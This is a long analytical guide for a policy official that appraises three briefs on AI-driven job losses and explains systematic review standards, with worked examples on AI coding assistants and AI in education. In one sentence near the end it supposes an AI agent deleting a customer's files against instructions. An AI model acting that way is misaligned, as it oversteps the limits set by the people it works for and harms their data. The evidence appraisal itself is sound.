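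The staff cite other forecasts to support their figure but change the wording. They write that Goldman Sachs predicted "the worldwide loss of" 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Goldman wrote that AI could expose the equivalent of that many jobs to automation. The staff's footnote gives the article's title, which is about generative AI raising world output by 7%, but the staff leave that out of their account. Similarly, McKinsey's "60 to 70%" is the share of employees' time spent on activities that AI could potentially automate. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman's forecast of actual displacement in the United States is 6 to 7% of the workforce if firms adopt AI widely, or about 10 to 12 million people out of 170 million. The staff's figure is eight to ten times as large.

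Their case that replacement has already begun rests on a table that lists each company's statements about AI beside its layoffs, profits and highest executive pay. Amazon's row pairs 27,000 layoffs since 2022 with a 2025 message in which its chief executive expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years". A prediction about future cuts can't show why earlier ones happened. Meta's row quotes its chief executive on superintelligence and does not mention jobs. JPMorgan Chase's row is the best evidence in the table, because an executive linked AI tools to an expected 10% fall in operations staff over about five years, but that is also a forecast.

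The staff change the meaning of one quotation by shortening it. In the summary, UnitedHealth expects that "AI will direct over half of our calls", which a reader could easily take to mean that AI will handle them. In the full sentence, which appears in the table, AI directs the calls "to the best resource", and routing a call is a smaller job than answering it.

The staff frame the report with the claim that productivity has risen by 150% since 1973 while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. The pay series covers only production and nonsupervisory employees, and it measures weekly earnings, which also fall when people work fewer hours. The official could ask for the same comparison with hourly pay, all employees and a different starting year. The comparison can show why the staff worry about who gains from AI, but not what AI will do, because it describes the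 decades before chatbots.

The staff caution that "no one knows exactly what will happen", and that the analysis reflects "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and represents one potential future. But Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* describes the same estimate as jobs that AI could "erase", "eliminate" and "replace", and as jobs that "could be automated". Only the last of these is close to what GPT-4.1 rated.

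The official can test how much the recommendations depend on the 97 million figure by replacing it with Goldman's 10 to 12 million. The case for most of them would not change. Whether workers should elect 45% of company boards, or whether Congress should ban share buybacks, depends mainly on who one thinks should control companies and share in their profits. The forecast matters more to the proposals for a robot tax and better unemployment insurance. The staff also want companies to report when automation is the reason for a layoff. That proposal is easier to justify on an uncertain forecast because it would cost little and produce evidence nobody has now.

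### Rinehart's reply

| Claim | Type | Source cited | What the source found | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff ignored research in which AI narrows gaps between workers | Descriptive | The Senate report | It contains none of the six studies he lists | Yes |
| New AI tools are reducing inequality | Causal | Six studies | Weaker performers gained more from AI | Only for performance at particular tasks |
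| 100 million losses would be at most 20% of normal turnover | Descriptive | Monthly job separations | 14 to 21% | Roughly, but the comparison is wrong |
| A small change in method moved an earlier forecast from 47% to 9% | Descriptive | His own 2019 review | Published estimates did differ by that much | Yes |
| A robot tax would be redundant | Recommendation | Existing taxes on capital | Firms already pay tax on investment and profit | Not by itself |

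Rinehart objects that the staff give no context for 100 million lost jobs in an economy of 170 million workers. He then writes that 4 to 6 million jobs are "lost" in any month, which makes 480 to 720 million separations over a decade. The 100 million looks much smaller next to that total than next to the workforce.

| Comparison for 100 million jobs | Working | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 100 ÷ 170 | 59% |
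| Separations at 4 million a month | 100 ÷ 480 | 21% |
| Separations at 6 million a month | 100 ÷ 720 | 14% |
| Jobs eliminated at 2 million a month | 100 ÷ 240 | 42% |

A separation happens whenever someone leaves an employer. Most separations are resignations, and many people who resign go straight to another job while their old employer hires a replacement. A café with ten staff might lose and replace eight of them each year. Over ten years it would have 80 separations and still have ten jobs. If the owner then installed ordering machines and eliminated five jobs, the loss would equal 6% of those separations but half of the café's jobs. The Senate staff were forecasting eliminated jobs, so total separations are the wrong comparison.

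The last row uses a figure from Pethokoukis, who works at the same think tank as Rinehart. He says nearly 2 million jobs are eliminated each month and that more are usually created. This is a closer comparison because it counts jobs that disappear, but it leaves out the new ones. The 59% describes the size of the staff's claim most directly, but employment would fall by that much only if nobody who lost a job found other work and firms created no new jobs.

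Employers can also shrink their workforce without extra separations, by not replacing people who leave. A count of separations would therefore miss most of the shortfall among young workers, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) traced mainly to reduced hiring.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* makes the same comparison better, because both of its figures count lost jobs. It estimates that AI will displace between 60,000 and 275,000 British jobs a year at the peak, compared with an average of 450,000 job losses a year over the past decade. The institute calls its estimates "relatively modest", which fits the low end better than the high end. The top estimate is 61% of an average year's losses, though only 0.8% of the labour force.

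Rinehart's comparison doesn't help his own case. He doubts the staff's forecast, and its size, 59% of all workers, is a good reason to doubt it, but calling the loss a fifth of ordinary turnover makes it sound normal. His point that forecasts of this kind vary widely with the method is much stronger, and it counts equally against a brief that relies on a small forecast. The 47% came from Oxford researchers. He attributes the 9% to the accountancy firm PwC, but it appears to come from a 2016 paper for the OECD by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. The mistake does not affect his point about method.

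His main charge is that the Senate staff cite research in which automation widened pay gaps but omit research in which AI narrowed gaps between workers. He is right about that, and the official could start reading with his running collection of such studies. But all six studies he lists support his view, and some other studies in the literature do not.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) ran a preregistered randomised experiment with 1,041 British workers to see how ChatGPT affects productivity and inequality. Their title, *No Great Equalizer*, gives their view, and the paper was two years old when Rinehart wrote. In a review dated 17 days before his reply, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues called the effect on inequality inconclusive. In controlled experiments with simple tasks, less experienced people and weaker performers tended to gain most, but results were mixed on complex tasks and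 in real workplaces. They add that some of the gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's answer unchanged and may learn nothing.

Rinehart may not have picked his six studies for their results, even though all six found narrowing. If half of a large literature found narrowing, six studies picked at random would all do so about 1.6% of the time. If 80% found it, they would do so about 26% of the time. Since most experiments have used simple tasks, 80% might be closer to the true share. Rinehart may have cited a fair sample of a literature that has mostly studied cases where AI helps weaker workers. The official should ask him about the complex tasks before accusing him of cherry-picking.

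A deeper problem is that these experiments don't measure income. One of the six, by Caplin and colleagues, measured performance. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from working with AI?* (2024), AI helped people of low ability more, and those who knew their own ability was low gained the most. The researchers concluded that AI reduces "performance inequality". Suppose two clerks score 40 and 80 on a test without AI, and 75 and 90 with it. The gap in their performance shrinks from 40 points to 15. If their employer then lays one of them off, the gap in their incomes grows to a full salary.

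Lichtinger argues more generally in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments give everyone the same tasks, so they reveal little about inequality between occupations, or between juniors and seniors who do different work. They also mostly study people whom AI is helping, and reveal less about people it replaces. Lichtinger co-wrote one of the American studies that found falling junior employment at firms adopting AI, so he has a view to defend, but readers can check his argument against the design of any of the six experiments. The theory is unsettled too. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026) lists both the hope that AI will let people without specialist expertise enter occupations previously closed to them and the worry that it will lower the returns to years of training. Both outcomes could follow from the result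 that Rinehart cites.

He has a good practical objection to the robot tax. Factories use programmable controllers in semi-automated production lines where people still run the machines, so the tax could fall on equipment that workers use. The Senate staff propose a direct tax on AI and automation without addressing this. But he also calls the tax redundant because companies already pay taxes on capital gains, profits and property, without addressing a 2020 study the staff cite. That study, by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, found that the US tax code favours investment in automation over labour. Listing the taxes on capital doesn't answer this finding, because the study compared them with the taxes on employing people.

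### TechEquity's 28 studies

| Claim | Type | Source cited | What the source found | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 studies find significant displacement, 13 find it unclear, and 2 expect new jobs to offset it | Descriptive | 28 studies, chosen by how widely news articles cited them | TechEquity's own sorting | Yes, for those 28 |
| The most rigorous studies are the most uncertain | Descriptive | The same 28 | The uncertain ones tend to use more varied data and "more cautious methods" | Not for research in general |
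| Those studies "don't make headlines" | Descriptive | The same 28 | News articles cited all of them widely | No |
| Many layoffs that companies blamed on AI had nothing to do with it | Causal | Earnings calls and financial filings | Firms had other reasons to cut jobs | Only a weaker claim |
| "We don't have to wait for a consensus to take action" | Recommendation | None | Nothing to check | Depends on what the action costs |

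TechEquity explains task exposure best of the three briefs, and its criticisms apply directly to the Senate report. It objects that more than half of the 13 alarming studies used an AI model to judge what AI could do, and that employers may not replace a worker just because AI can do some of the work. Its description is partly too simple, though, because it says researchers ask whether AI could do a task at least as well as an expert, while the best-known American score is based on whether AI could save time.

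The group also warns against relying only on AI companies' data, such as Anthropic's exposure measure, which gives full weight to fully automated use of Claude and half weight to use that assists a person.

The weak point is how TechEquity chose its sample. Journalists had already filtered the 28 studies, which can create a link between uncertainty and rigour where none exists. Imagine 400 studies in which rigour and conclusions are unrelated, with 100 rigorous and alarming, 100 weak and alarming, 100 rigorous and uncertain, and 100 weak and uncertain. Suppose journalists cover ten studies from each of the first three groups and none from the last, because a weak study with an uncertain result is not very newsworthy. All ten uncertain studies that reach the public are then rigorous, but only ten of the 20 alarming ones are. A reviewer who worked from the press coverage would wrongly conclude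 that uncertain studies are more rigorous in general, when the two groups are equally rigorous across all 400.

Nobody knows whether journalists behave this way, so TechEquity's statement could still be true of the whole literature. Testing it would require a sample chosen by topic and date. It would also help if somebody graded the methods without seeing the conclusions, because counting "cautious methods" towards rigour favours studies with cautious conclusions.

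The statement that uncertain studies don't make headlines is false. Every study in the sample was included because news articles cited it widely, and 13 of them are uncertain. To show that the uncertain studies got less coverage than the alarming ones, TechEquity would have to compare how often news articles cited each group.

Sorting studies by conclusion also loses a lot of information. All of these sentences are true of the same 13, 13 and 2:

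- Nearly half of the most cited studies (46%) find that AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement.
- More than half (54%) do not.
- Only 7% expect new jobs to make up for the losses.

The first category mixes studies of what has happened with forecasts of what will. There is also no obvious category for a study that looked for an effect and found none. The Danish study of chatbot use, for example, is neither "unclear" nor a finding that new jobs offset the losses. The Stanford payroll study is just as hard to categorize, because the shortfall it found was confined to young workers. Both studies might be right about different people, which a count of studies in each category can't show.

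Counting conclusions also treats a small study as equal to a large one, and can hide an effect that every study shares. Suppose ten independent studies each estimate that AI reduced employment in some occupation by 5%, with a margin of error of 6 points either way. Taken alone, each result is unclear because the true effect could be zero. Pooled, they give the same 5% estimate with a margin of about 2 points (6 ÷ √10), a range that excludes zero. A reviewer who only counted conclusions would report ten unclear results and miss the reduction.

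Still, TechEquity fairly describes today's evidence as "far less settled than the headlines suggest." Brookings came to a similar view by a different route, and adds that findings from current data are necessarily weak signals about the future, so the lack of settled evidence shouldn't reassure anyone about later years.

The group is less careful about layoffs. It complains that exposure studies can't separate AI from employers' other reasons for cutting jobs, but then claims to separate them itself. It writes that companies had hired too many people in the pandemic or wanted to impress investors, and "let AI take the blame". Some companies surely did. But the group's evidence is what companies told investors, and a company that would mislead journalists about AI might also mislead investors about over-hiring. A layoff can also have more than one cause, so a filing that mentions over-hiring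 does not show that AI had "nothing to do" with the layoff. Fortune reports similar concerns about "AI washing", but those are based on the gap between forecasts and economy-wide data, which can't show why a particular firm cut jobs.

### What is left

When an executive talks about AI and cuts jobs, the Senate staff conclude that AI is replacing workers, while TechEquity concludes that AI is an excuse for the cuts. This disagreement affects the staff's proposal that companies report layoffs caused by automation. If TechEquity is right, firms that want to look modern would report too many. If Congress also passed a robot tax, firms would have a reason to report too few. The official would therefore want somebody to audit the reports.

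The three documents help less with the minister's question about wage insurance than their length suggests, because none includes an estimate of how many people lose a job to AI and then take a lower-paid one. There is some common ground on policy, though. The Senate staff want better unemployment insurance, and Rinehart writes that even if AI turns out to be different from earlier technologies, that would be an argument for "better transition assistance". Wage insurance is a kind of transition assistance, so the official could ask both what evidence of job losses would persuade them to support it.

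| Brief | What survives | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Senate staff | Earlier automation changed who earns what. Some large employers expect AI to shrink parts of their workforce | The 97 million. The use of past layoffs as evidence of replacement by AI |
| Rinehart | The staff left out evidence that AI helps weaker performers. Forecasts swing with the method. A robot tax is hard to define | "AI tools are reducing inequality", if that means income. The comparison with separations |
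| TechEquity | Task exposure does not measure job losses. The evidence on displacement so far is unsettled | The claim about rigour, beyond these 28 studies. The claim that uncertain studies don't make headlines. "Nothing to do with" AI |

The remaining disagreements are mostly about assumptions. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts opinions on AI and jobs by their core assumptions, such as whether AI will replace much white-collar work within about a decade or gradually displace and assist workers. This helps an official more than a count of conclusions would, because she can ask what evidence would bear on each assumption.

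| What they still disagree about | Senate staff | Rinehart | TechEquity | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies tell the truth when they credit AI for job cuts? | Largely yes | Does not discuss it | Often not | Audited records of who or what now does the work |
| Will AI widen the gaps between workers? | Yes, unless workers gain power | The evidence points to narrowing | Does not discuss it | Pay and employment across occupations, not test scores |
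| How many of the people affected will find other work? | Too few, because AI could take the new jobs too | Ordinary turnover is already large | Unclear | Following displaced workers for several years |
| Should the government act before the evidence is in? | Yes, with sweeping reforms | Not with a robot tax | Yes | Partly the cost of each measure, partly values |

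## Using systematic review standards

The Senate staff, Rinehart and TechEquity each chose which studies to summarise, and only TechEquity explained how. Systematic reviewers give up much of that freedom by publishing their rules for choosing studies in advance, so readers can check whether they followed them. The method developed in medicine and takes longer than most officials can wait. But officials can use parts of it when reading a brief, and can apply its standards to judge an existing review.

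### The steps in order

The official's two briefs argue about how many jobs AI will destroy, and neither reviews the evidence on whether wage insurance works. Suppose she asks a university team to do that. The team would work like this:

1. Write the question. It names the people (workers who lost a job), the intervention (wage insurance), the comparison (ordinary unemployment benefit) and the outcome (earnings over the next four years).
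2. Publish a protocol, a dated document that sets out every later step.
3. Search several databases and the reference lists of relevant papers, and record the search terms and dates so that another team could repeat the search.
4. Apply the protocol's inclusion rules, for example that a study must have a comparison group. Two people judge each paper separately and then compare their decisions.
5. Appraise each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design pushed the result in one direction.
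6. Combine the results. If the studies are similar enough, the team pools them in a meta-analysis. If not, it writes a structured narrative that groups the studies by design or setting and reports all of them, including the awkward ones.
7. Rate how certain the evidence is for each outcome.

The official's test for omission was a rough version of the first four steps. The protocol matters most on a contested topic, because a team that has already read the studies can nearly always think of a respectable reason to exclude one it dislikes, and may do so without noticing. The team can still change the protocol later if it reports and explains the change.

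### What each standard is for

| Standard | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PRISMA 2020 | Authors writing up a review | What they should report |
| AMSTAR 2 | Readers of a finished review | How well the authors planned and carried it out |
| ROBIS | Readers of a finished review, mainly people who write guidelines | Whether the way the authors worked could have distorted the conclusions |
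| GRADE | Reviewers and the panels that use their reviews | How certain the evidence is for one outcome |

"PRISMA-compliant" describes what a review reports, not how good it is, though a brief may use the term as a mark of quality. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items to report, including the full search terms for every database, how many people screened each paper, and any competing interests. It also says the list should not be used to assess a review's conduct or quality. A team could search one database, let one person pick the studies, and satisfy PRISMA by reporting both facts. The list is still useful because readers can't judge a search that a review doesn't describe.

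*AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) has sixteen questions for judging the review itself. Shea and colleagues consider seven of them critical: whether the reviewers registered a protocol, searched adequately, justified each exclusion, assessed the studies' risk of bias, pooled the studies properly, allowed for risk of bias in their conclusions, and looked for publication bias (the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones). One critical flaw lowers confidence in the review to "low", and two or more lower it to "critically low". They advise against adding up the answers, because a good total can hide a critical flaw. Two testers needed 15 to 32 minutes per review, not counting the time to read it.

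*ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) overlaps with AMSTAR 2 but concentrates on bias. Its first phase, comparing the review's question with the assessor's own, is optional, but an official should never skip it, because an excellent review of AI in call centres may have no bearing on wage insurance. The assessor then looks for problems in four areas (eligibility rules, search and selection, data collection and appraisal, and synthesis) before judging the review as a whole. A review can have a low risk of bias even if every study in it has a high one, provided the reviewers recognised this and drew suitably weak conclusions.

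Applying these tools takes judgement. When two people used ROBIS on the same eight reviews, they gave the same rating in 26 of 40 cases and opposite ratings in four. So if a lot depends on a review, two people should rate it separately and discuss any differences.

### How GRADE rates certainty

GRADE users rate the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, explains the lower two ratings in its training slides, *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021). "Low" means that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and "very low" means that it probably is.

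Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who receive a treatment without random assignment may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully remove. Some reviewers assess non-randomised studies with ROBINS-I, a detailed tool that already covers this problem, so they start these studies at high and then rate them down. They should end up with about the same rating.

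Reviewers can lower the rating from its starting level for any of five reasons, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) set out in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, part of Cochrane's handbook.

| Reason to lower | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies could have pushed the results one way | Researchers guess which firms use AI from their job advertisements |
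| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Junior jobs fell at American firms that adopted AI but not at Danish ones |
| Indirectness | The studies cover different people, tools or outcomes from those in the decision | An author cites evidence on hiring to support wage insurance |
| Imprecision | The range of plausible effects includes values that would lead to different decisions | In the biology trial, AI might have lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it |
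| Publication bias | Unwelcome results are missing | A company never publishes a study of jobs lost to its own product |

Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows steadily with the dose, or if the likely biases would all reduce the estimated effect, so that the true effect is probably larger.

The Stanford payroll study found a 19% shortfall in young people's jobs. Nobody assigned AI to occupations at random, so its evidence starts at a low rating under GRADE. The shortfall is concentrated in the most exposed jobs, which looks a little like a dose effect, but it halves after controlling for education, so raising the rating would be generous. The effect is also smaller than GRADE's usual threshold for a large effect, which is roughly a doubling or halving of the risk. The rating therefore stays low, and a reviewer would write that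 AI "may" have reduced young people's employment in these jobs. This is more useful to a minister than the strict author's "no effect" or the lenient author's "already taking young people's first jobs".

### Putting AMSTAR 2's questions to a brief

Almost any brief would be rated "critically low" on the full AMSTAR 2, because it would have neither a protocol nor a list of excluded studies. The rating wouldn't help anyone choose between two briefs, but the AMSTAR 2 questions are still worth sending to both authors.

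| What AMSTAR 2 covers | What to ask the brief's author | An answer that should worry the official |
|---|---|---|
| The review question | Which workers, which AI tools, compared with what, and which outcome? | "The effect of AI on work" |
| The protocol | Did you decide what to include before you read the results? | No answer |
| The search | Where did you look, and when did you last look? | "These are the best-known studies" |
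| Excluded studies | Which relevant studies did you leave out, and why? | "None", on a question where researchers disagree |
| Risk of bias | Which of your studies are weakest, and does your conclusion hold without them? | "They are all peer reviewed" |
| Differences between results | Why do your studies disagree with one another? | "They don't" |
| Funding of the studies | Who paid for the research you cite? | "I haven't checked" |
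| Funding of the review | Who paid for this brief, and what do they want? | A reply that names a project but no funder |

The best-known evidence for asking about funding comes from research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, published by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero in 1998, analyzed 106 reviews. Of the 31 written by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The pattern remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status.

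Most of those reviews were not systematic by today's standards, and the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, a reader could have predicted most of the conclusions from the authors' industry ties. Shea and colleagues ask about funding separately because its influence may not show up as a flaw in a study's design. They had in mind evidence that industry-funded health studies sometimes favoured the sponsor's products and were less likely to be published.

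### A worked example: AI assistants for programmers

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, May 2026) pooled the research on whether generative AI makes programmers more productive. A company that sells coding assistants could accurately quote it for a statistically significant gain, while a sceptic could accurately quote it for finding no significant gain in companies or open-source projects.

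The team registered its plan on 4 December 2025 and searched four databases for work published up to 5 December. The search returned 10,115 records, from which 17 studies met the inclusion criteria, and the team found six more by following citations. Fourteen of the 23 studies measured productivity and supplied 16 estimates. The team also reports that it dropped two planned analyses and explains why.

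Selection was the weakest step. According to the methods section, the first author screened studies alone, although a note on contributions credits two people. The paper gives the number of studies excluded for each reason but doesn't name them. It also doesn't report who funded the included studies, one of which has authors from GitHub, which sells the Copilot assistant. A strict reader using AMSTAR 2 would treat the missing list of excluded studies as a critical flaw. She could ask for the list, since Shea and colleagues say that a flaw need not be fatal if the authors can supply the missing information.

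Maier and colleagues put the pooled effect at a Hedges' g of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a correction for small samples. Reviewers need a common unit because some studies timed tasks and others counted commits, which are saved changes to a program's code. If a task takes 100 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a g of 0.33 means finishing about 10 minutes sooner. If the standard deviation is 60 minutes, it means finishing about 20 minutes sooner. A hurried author could easily misread 0.33 as "33% more productive".

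*Heterogeneity* is the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure, I², is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between the studies, and here it was 99%. I² does not measure how big those differences are, so the official also needs the estimated variance of the true effects, which was 0.22, giving a standard deviation of 0.47. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.6 and 1.2 (0.33 ± 1.96 × 0.47), and the assistants would make programmers less productive in roughly a quarter of settings.

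The confidence interval is much narrower because it describes uncertainty about the average. A manager's own firm may be far from average. At one point, Maier and colleagues mistakenly describe the confidence interval as the expected range of true effects.

High heterogeneity also makes the studies' weights more equal. Maier and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that each study estimates its own true effect, and weighted each study by 1 ÷ (its sampling variance + 0.22). A precise study with a sampling variance of 0.001 gets a weight of 4.5, and a small one with a variance of 0.05 gets 3.7. The first is fifty times as precise but gets only about a fifth more weight, so small, weak studies have a lot of influence on the average.

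The six estimates with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.45. The ten with a higher risk averaged 0.50, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.80. If the two groups had the same true effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. Because 9% is above the conventional 5% threshold, Maier and colleagues call their findings robust regardless of study quality. I think that's too strong, because a test on 16 estimates can easily miss a real difference, and 0.08 is a quarter of the headline figure.

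The average also varied by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. But all seven laboratory estimates are in the higher-risk group, so we can't tell from the data whether weak designs or artificial tasks inflated the overall average. Under either explanation, an official interested in real workplaces should expect less than 0.33 from the tools in these studies.

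Reviewers check for publication bias with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its precision. Precise studies should cluster near the true effect and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides, so a gap on one side suggests that some results were never published. In *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power*, Fernández Salguero (2025) describes a famous case in which two economists pooled 64 American studies of the minimum wage and found severe bias towards results that showed job losses. After they corrected for it, the evidence of job losses almost disappeared.

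For the programming studies, two tests gave different results. Egger's test, which checks whether imprecise studies report bigger effects, was strongly positive (p < 0.001). The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel and adds them, added none. Maier and colleagues suggest that the funnel is lopsided because of real differences between the studies, not missing results. This is plausible, because laboratory experiments tend to be small and had the biggest effects. But trim-and-fill is unreliable when true effects vary this much, and Shea and colleagues warn that a negative test doesn't rule out publication bias, so it is still unclear whether results are missing.

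Suppose the official wants to rate the claim that AI assistants make professional programmers more productive at work.

| Step | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10 of the 14 studies were randomised | High |
| Risk of bias | 10 of the 16 estimates have a higher risk, and their average is much larger | Down one, to moderate |
| Inconsistency | Effects vary enormously, and the setting explains only about a third of it | Down one, to low |
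| Indirectness | 7 of the 16 estimates come from laboratories, and at least 9 from tools built on GPT-3.5 or older models | Down one, to very low |
| Imprecision | The interval excludes zero | No change |
| Publication bias | The tests disagree | No change |

Each of these is a judgement call. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues lower the rating for imprecision when the interval crosses the smallest effect that would matter, so an official who cares only about gains above 0.2 would also lower the rating for imprecision. Reviewers also set their own cut-offs for inconsistency. In *Effects of Aerobic Exercise on Endogenous Estrogens and Body Composition in Women*, a health review, an I² of 75% or more could lower the rating by two levels if the effects also varied markedly without explanation.

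She could also follow Guyatt and colleagues' advice to use only the low-risk studies when they provide substantial evidence and disagree with the rest. She would then have no reason to lower the rating for risk of bias. But the interval from −0.29 to 0.45 includes both a noticeable loss and a noticeable gain, which usually lowers the rating by two levels, and the age of the tools lowers it by another, so the rating would still be very low.

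The narrower claim that early assistants sped up short programming tasks in experiments would get a higher rating. A "very low" rating also doesn't mean that today's tools don't work, because these studies mostly measured something closer to autocomplete, and programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents.

### Keeping a review up to date

Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of students learning to program. Students who had learned with AI did no better in exams without it (−0.06), but much better when they could use AI in the exam (0.76). The overall effect was 0.14, which could easily have been chance. In mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled effect of 0.52, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72. A company that sells tutoring software would probably quote the most favourable of these figures.

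The mathematics project is a living meta-analysis, meaning the team searches again every two months, adds new studies and publishes a numbered version. Version 6, from November 2026, covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants, and the last search was on 1 October. A conventional review is often a year out of date when it is published.

Living reviews also make it easier to correct mistakes. For version 6 the team removed one study whose control group it had misclassified, and another that had used other researchers' data without acknowledgement. An ordinary journal article is much harder to fix. In 2025 Wang and Fan published a meta-analysis that reported large benefits from ChatGPT. Six days later, three other researchers published a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias. The original became one of the most cited meta-analyses on the subject, while the reanalysis got far less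 attention, and the journal did not retract the original until 22 April 2026. Strohmaier and colleagues also describe an audit by O'Neill (2026) of 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education, which found serious problems in all of them. Officials should therefore give a meta-analysis little weight until somebody has appraised it.

The details in the mathematics review matter more than its overall effect of 0.52. The effect was 0.68 where AI supplemented ordinary teaching and 0.09 where it replaced the teacher, though only four studies tested replacement. Individually randomised trials averaged 0.35. The team found weak evidence against publication bias, but the bias-adjusted estimate has an interval from 0.00 to 0.72. An author could reasonably cite this review to support giving pupils AI tools alongside their lessons, but not to support employing fewer teachers.

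A living review loses some of the protection of a fixed protocol. In version 6 the team began to analyse how long pupils used AI and whether they worked alone or in groups, and these immediately became two of its three strongest explanations for the differences between studies. The team disclosed the changes and checked how far the results depended on its statistical assumptions. Support for the finding on groups ranged from moderate to strong. But the team found these patterns in studies it had mostly already collected, so the next few versions will be a better test of them.

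### Objections to using the method on AI

The most practical objection is time, since conventional reviews take from six months to over a year (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026, *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*). An official whose minister decides next month can't commission one, but she can spend an afternoon appraising an existing one. She can also ask for a quicker review that skips some steps, such as screening by a second reviewer, as long as the reviewers report what they skipped.

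AI models also change faster than reviewers can publish. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a February 2025 review that discussed weaknesses in ChatGPT's mathematics, most of which later versions had fixed. Updating reviews more often only partly helps, because the primary studies also lag behind the models. Maier and colleagues found that the average effect on programmers stayed stable as newer studies came out, and suggested that the gains may not come from better models. But their analysis orders studies by publication date, and at least one study from 2025 examined a tool built on GPT-3. If later studies also took place more often in real workplaces, where the effects are smaller, a stable average could hide an improvement.

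Reviewers can avoid some of this by choosing questions whose answers go out of date slowly. Governments tried wage insurance for workers displaced by trade long before chatbots existed, and what happened to those workers' earnings doesn't depend on the latest model. I expect a systematic review would be more useful to the official on wage insurance than on how many jobs AI will destroy.

Critics also object that reviewers pool studies of quite different things. O'Neill complains that research on whether "AI" improves learning treats AI as one kind of lesson. This is a fair complaint about many meta-analyses, including to some extent the one on programmers, which averages minutes saved on set exercises with counts of commits in open-source projects. The remedy is to pool only similar studies, or to write a structured narrative instead. Often the differences between the studies are the most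 useful finding, as with the difference between using AI to replace teachers and using it to supplement them.

Even a sound average may not apply where the official works. A reader should look for the group of studies closest to her case and for the range of true effects, and should lower the rating for indirectness if neither closely matches her case. If the reviewers report only the average and its confidence interval, she can work out the range from the variance of the true effects, as above.

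I worry most about the objection that inclusion rules can shut out risks without precedent. A reviewer who accepts only controlled studies will find none on a disaster that has never happened, and a careless author will then write that there is "no evidence" of danger. GRADE is more flexible than its critics may expect. Guyatt and colleagues allow high certainty without a control group when a harm happens only to people who receive the treatment. In their example, a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 1.64 per 1,000 had serious bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Hardly anyone else gets a perforated bowel in a given month, so a comparison group would add little. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent deletes a customer's files against instructions, investigators don't need a control group to establish that AI agents can do this.

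Systematic review standards help only with harms that have already happened. For harms that haven't, a reviewer should report that there are no eligible studies and stop there. The minister still has to weigh the cost of acting against the loss it might prevent, perhaps with advice from a panel of experts.

### Letting AI do part of the reviewing

AI systems can already shorten the work, though published tests lag behind the technology. Shafqat and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM on 244 documents about AI and work, including research papers, industry reports, policy briefs and news articles. Two experts had already judged which documents were relevant, and they agreed on 92% of them.

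| Task | How the systems did |
|---|---|
| Screening documents for relevance | Claude was right most often (83%). GPT-5 found the most relevant documents (92%) but kept too many irrelevant ones |
| Extracting details | Over 90% correct for titles and publishers. Up to 40% of attempts on authors and references were wrong or incomplete |
| Analysing each document | About 4 out of 5 for summaries of methods, but about 3 for future directions, and weak on limitations |
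| Combining the sources | GPT-5 and NotebookLM wrote the most detailed accounts, but all four neglected topics such as workers' well-being |

The screening scores are less impressive than they look. The experts kept about three quarters of the documents, so a program that accepted everything would have scored about 75%. Gemini and NotebookLM scored 74%. In a real search, nearly everything is irrelevant. Maier and colleagues had 8,425 titles and abstracts to screen after removing duplicates, and only 17 papers belonged in the review. A model that found 92% of relevant papers would miss one or two of the 17. If it also wrongly kept a fifth of the rest, people would have about 1,700 abstracts to read. That would save a great deal of work, and a tired human screener might also miss one or two papers.

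All four systems date from 2025, and much more capable models have replaced them, so current models would probably do better. The weakness on limitations is worth retesting first, because appraising studies is the part of a brief where help is most needed.

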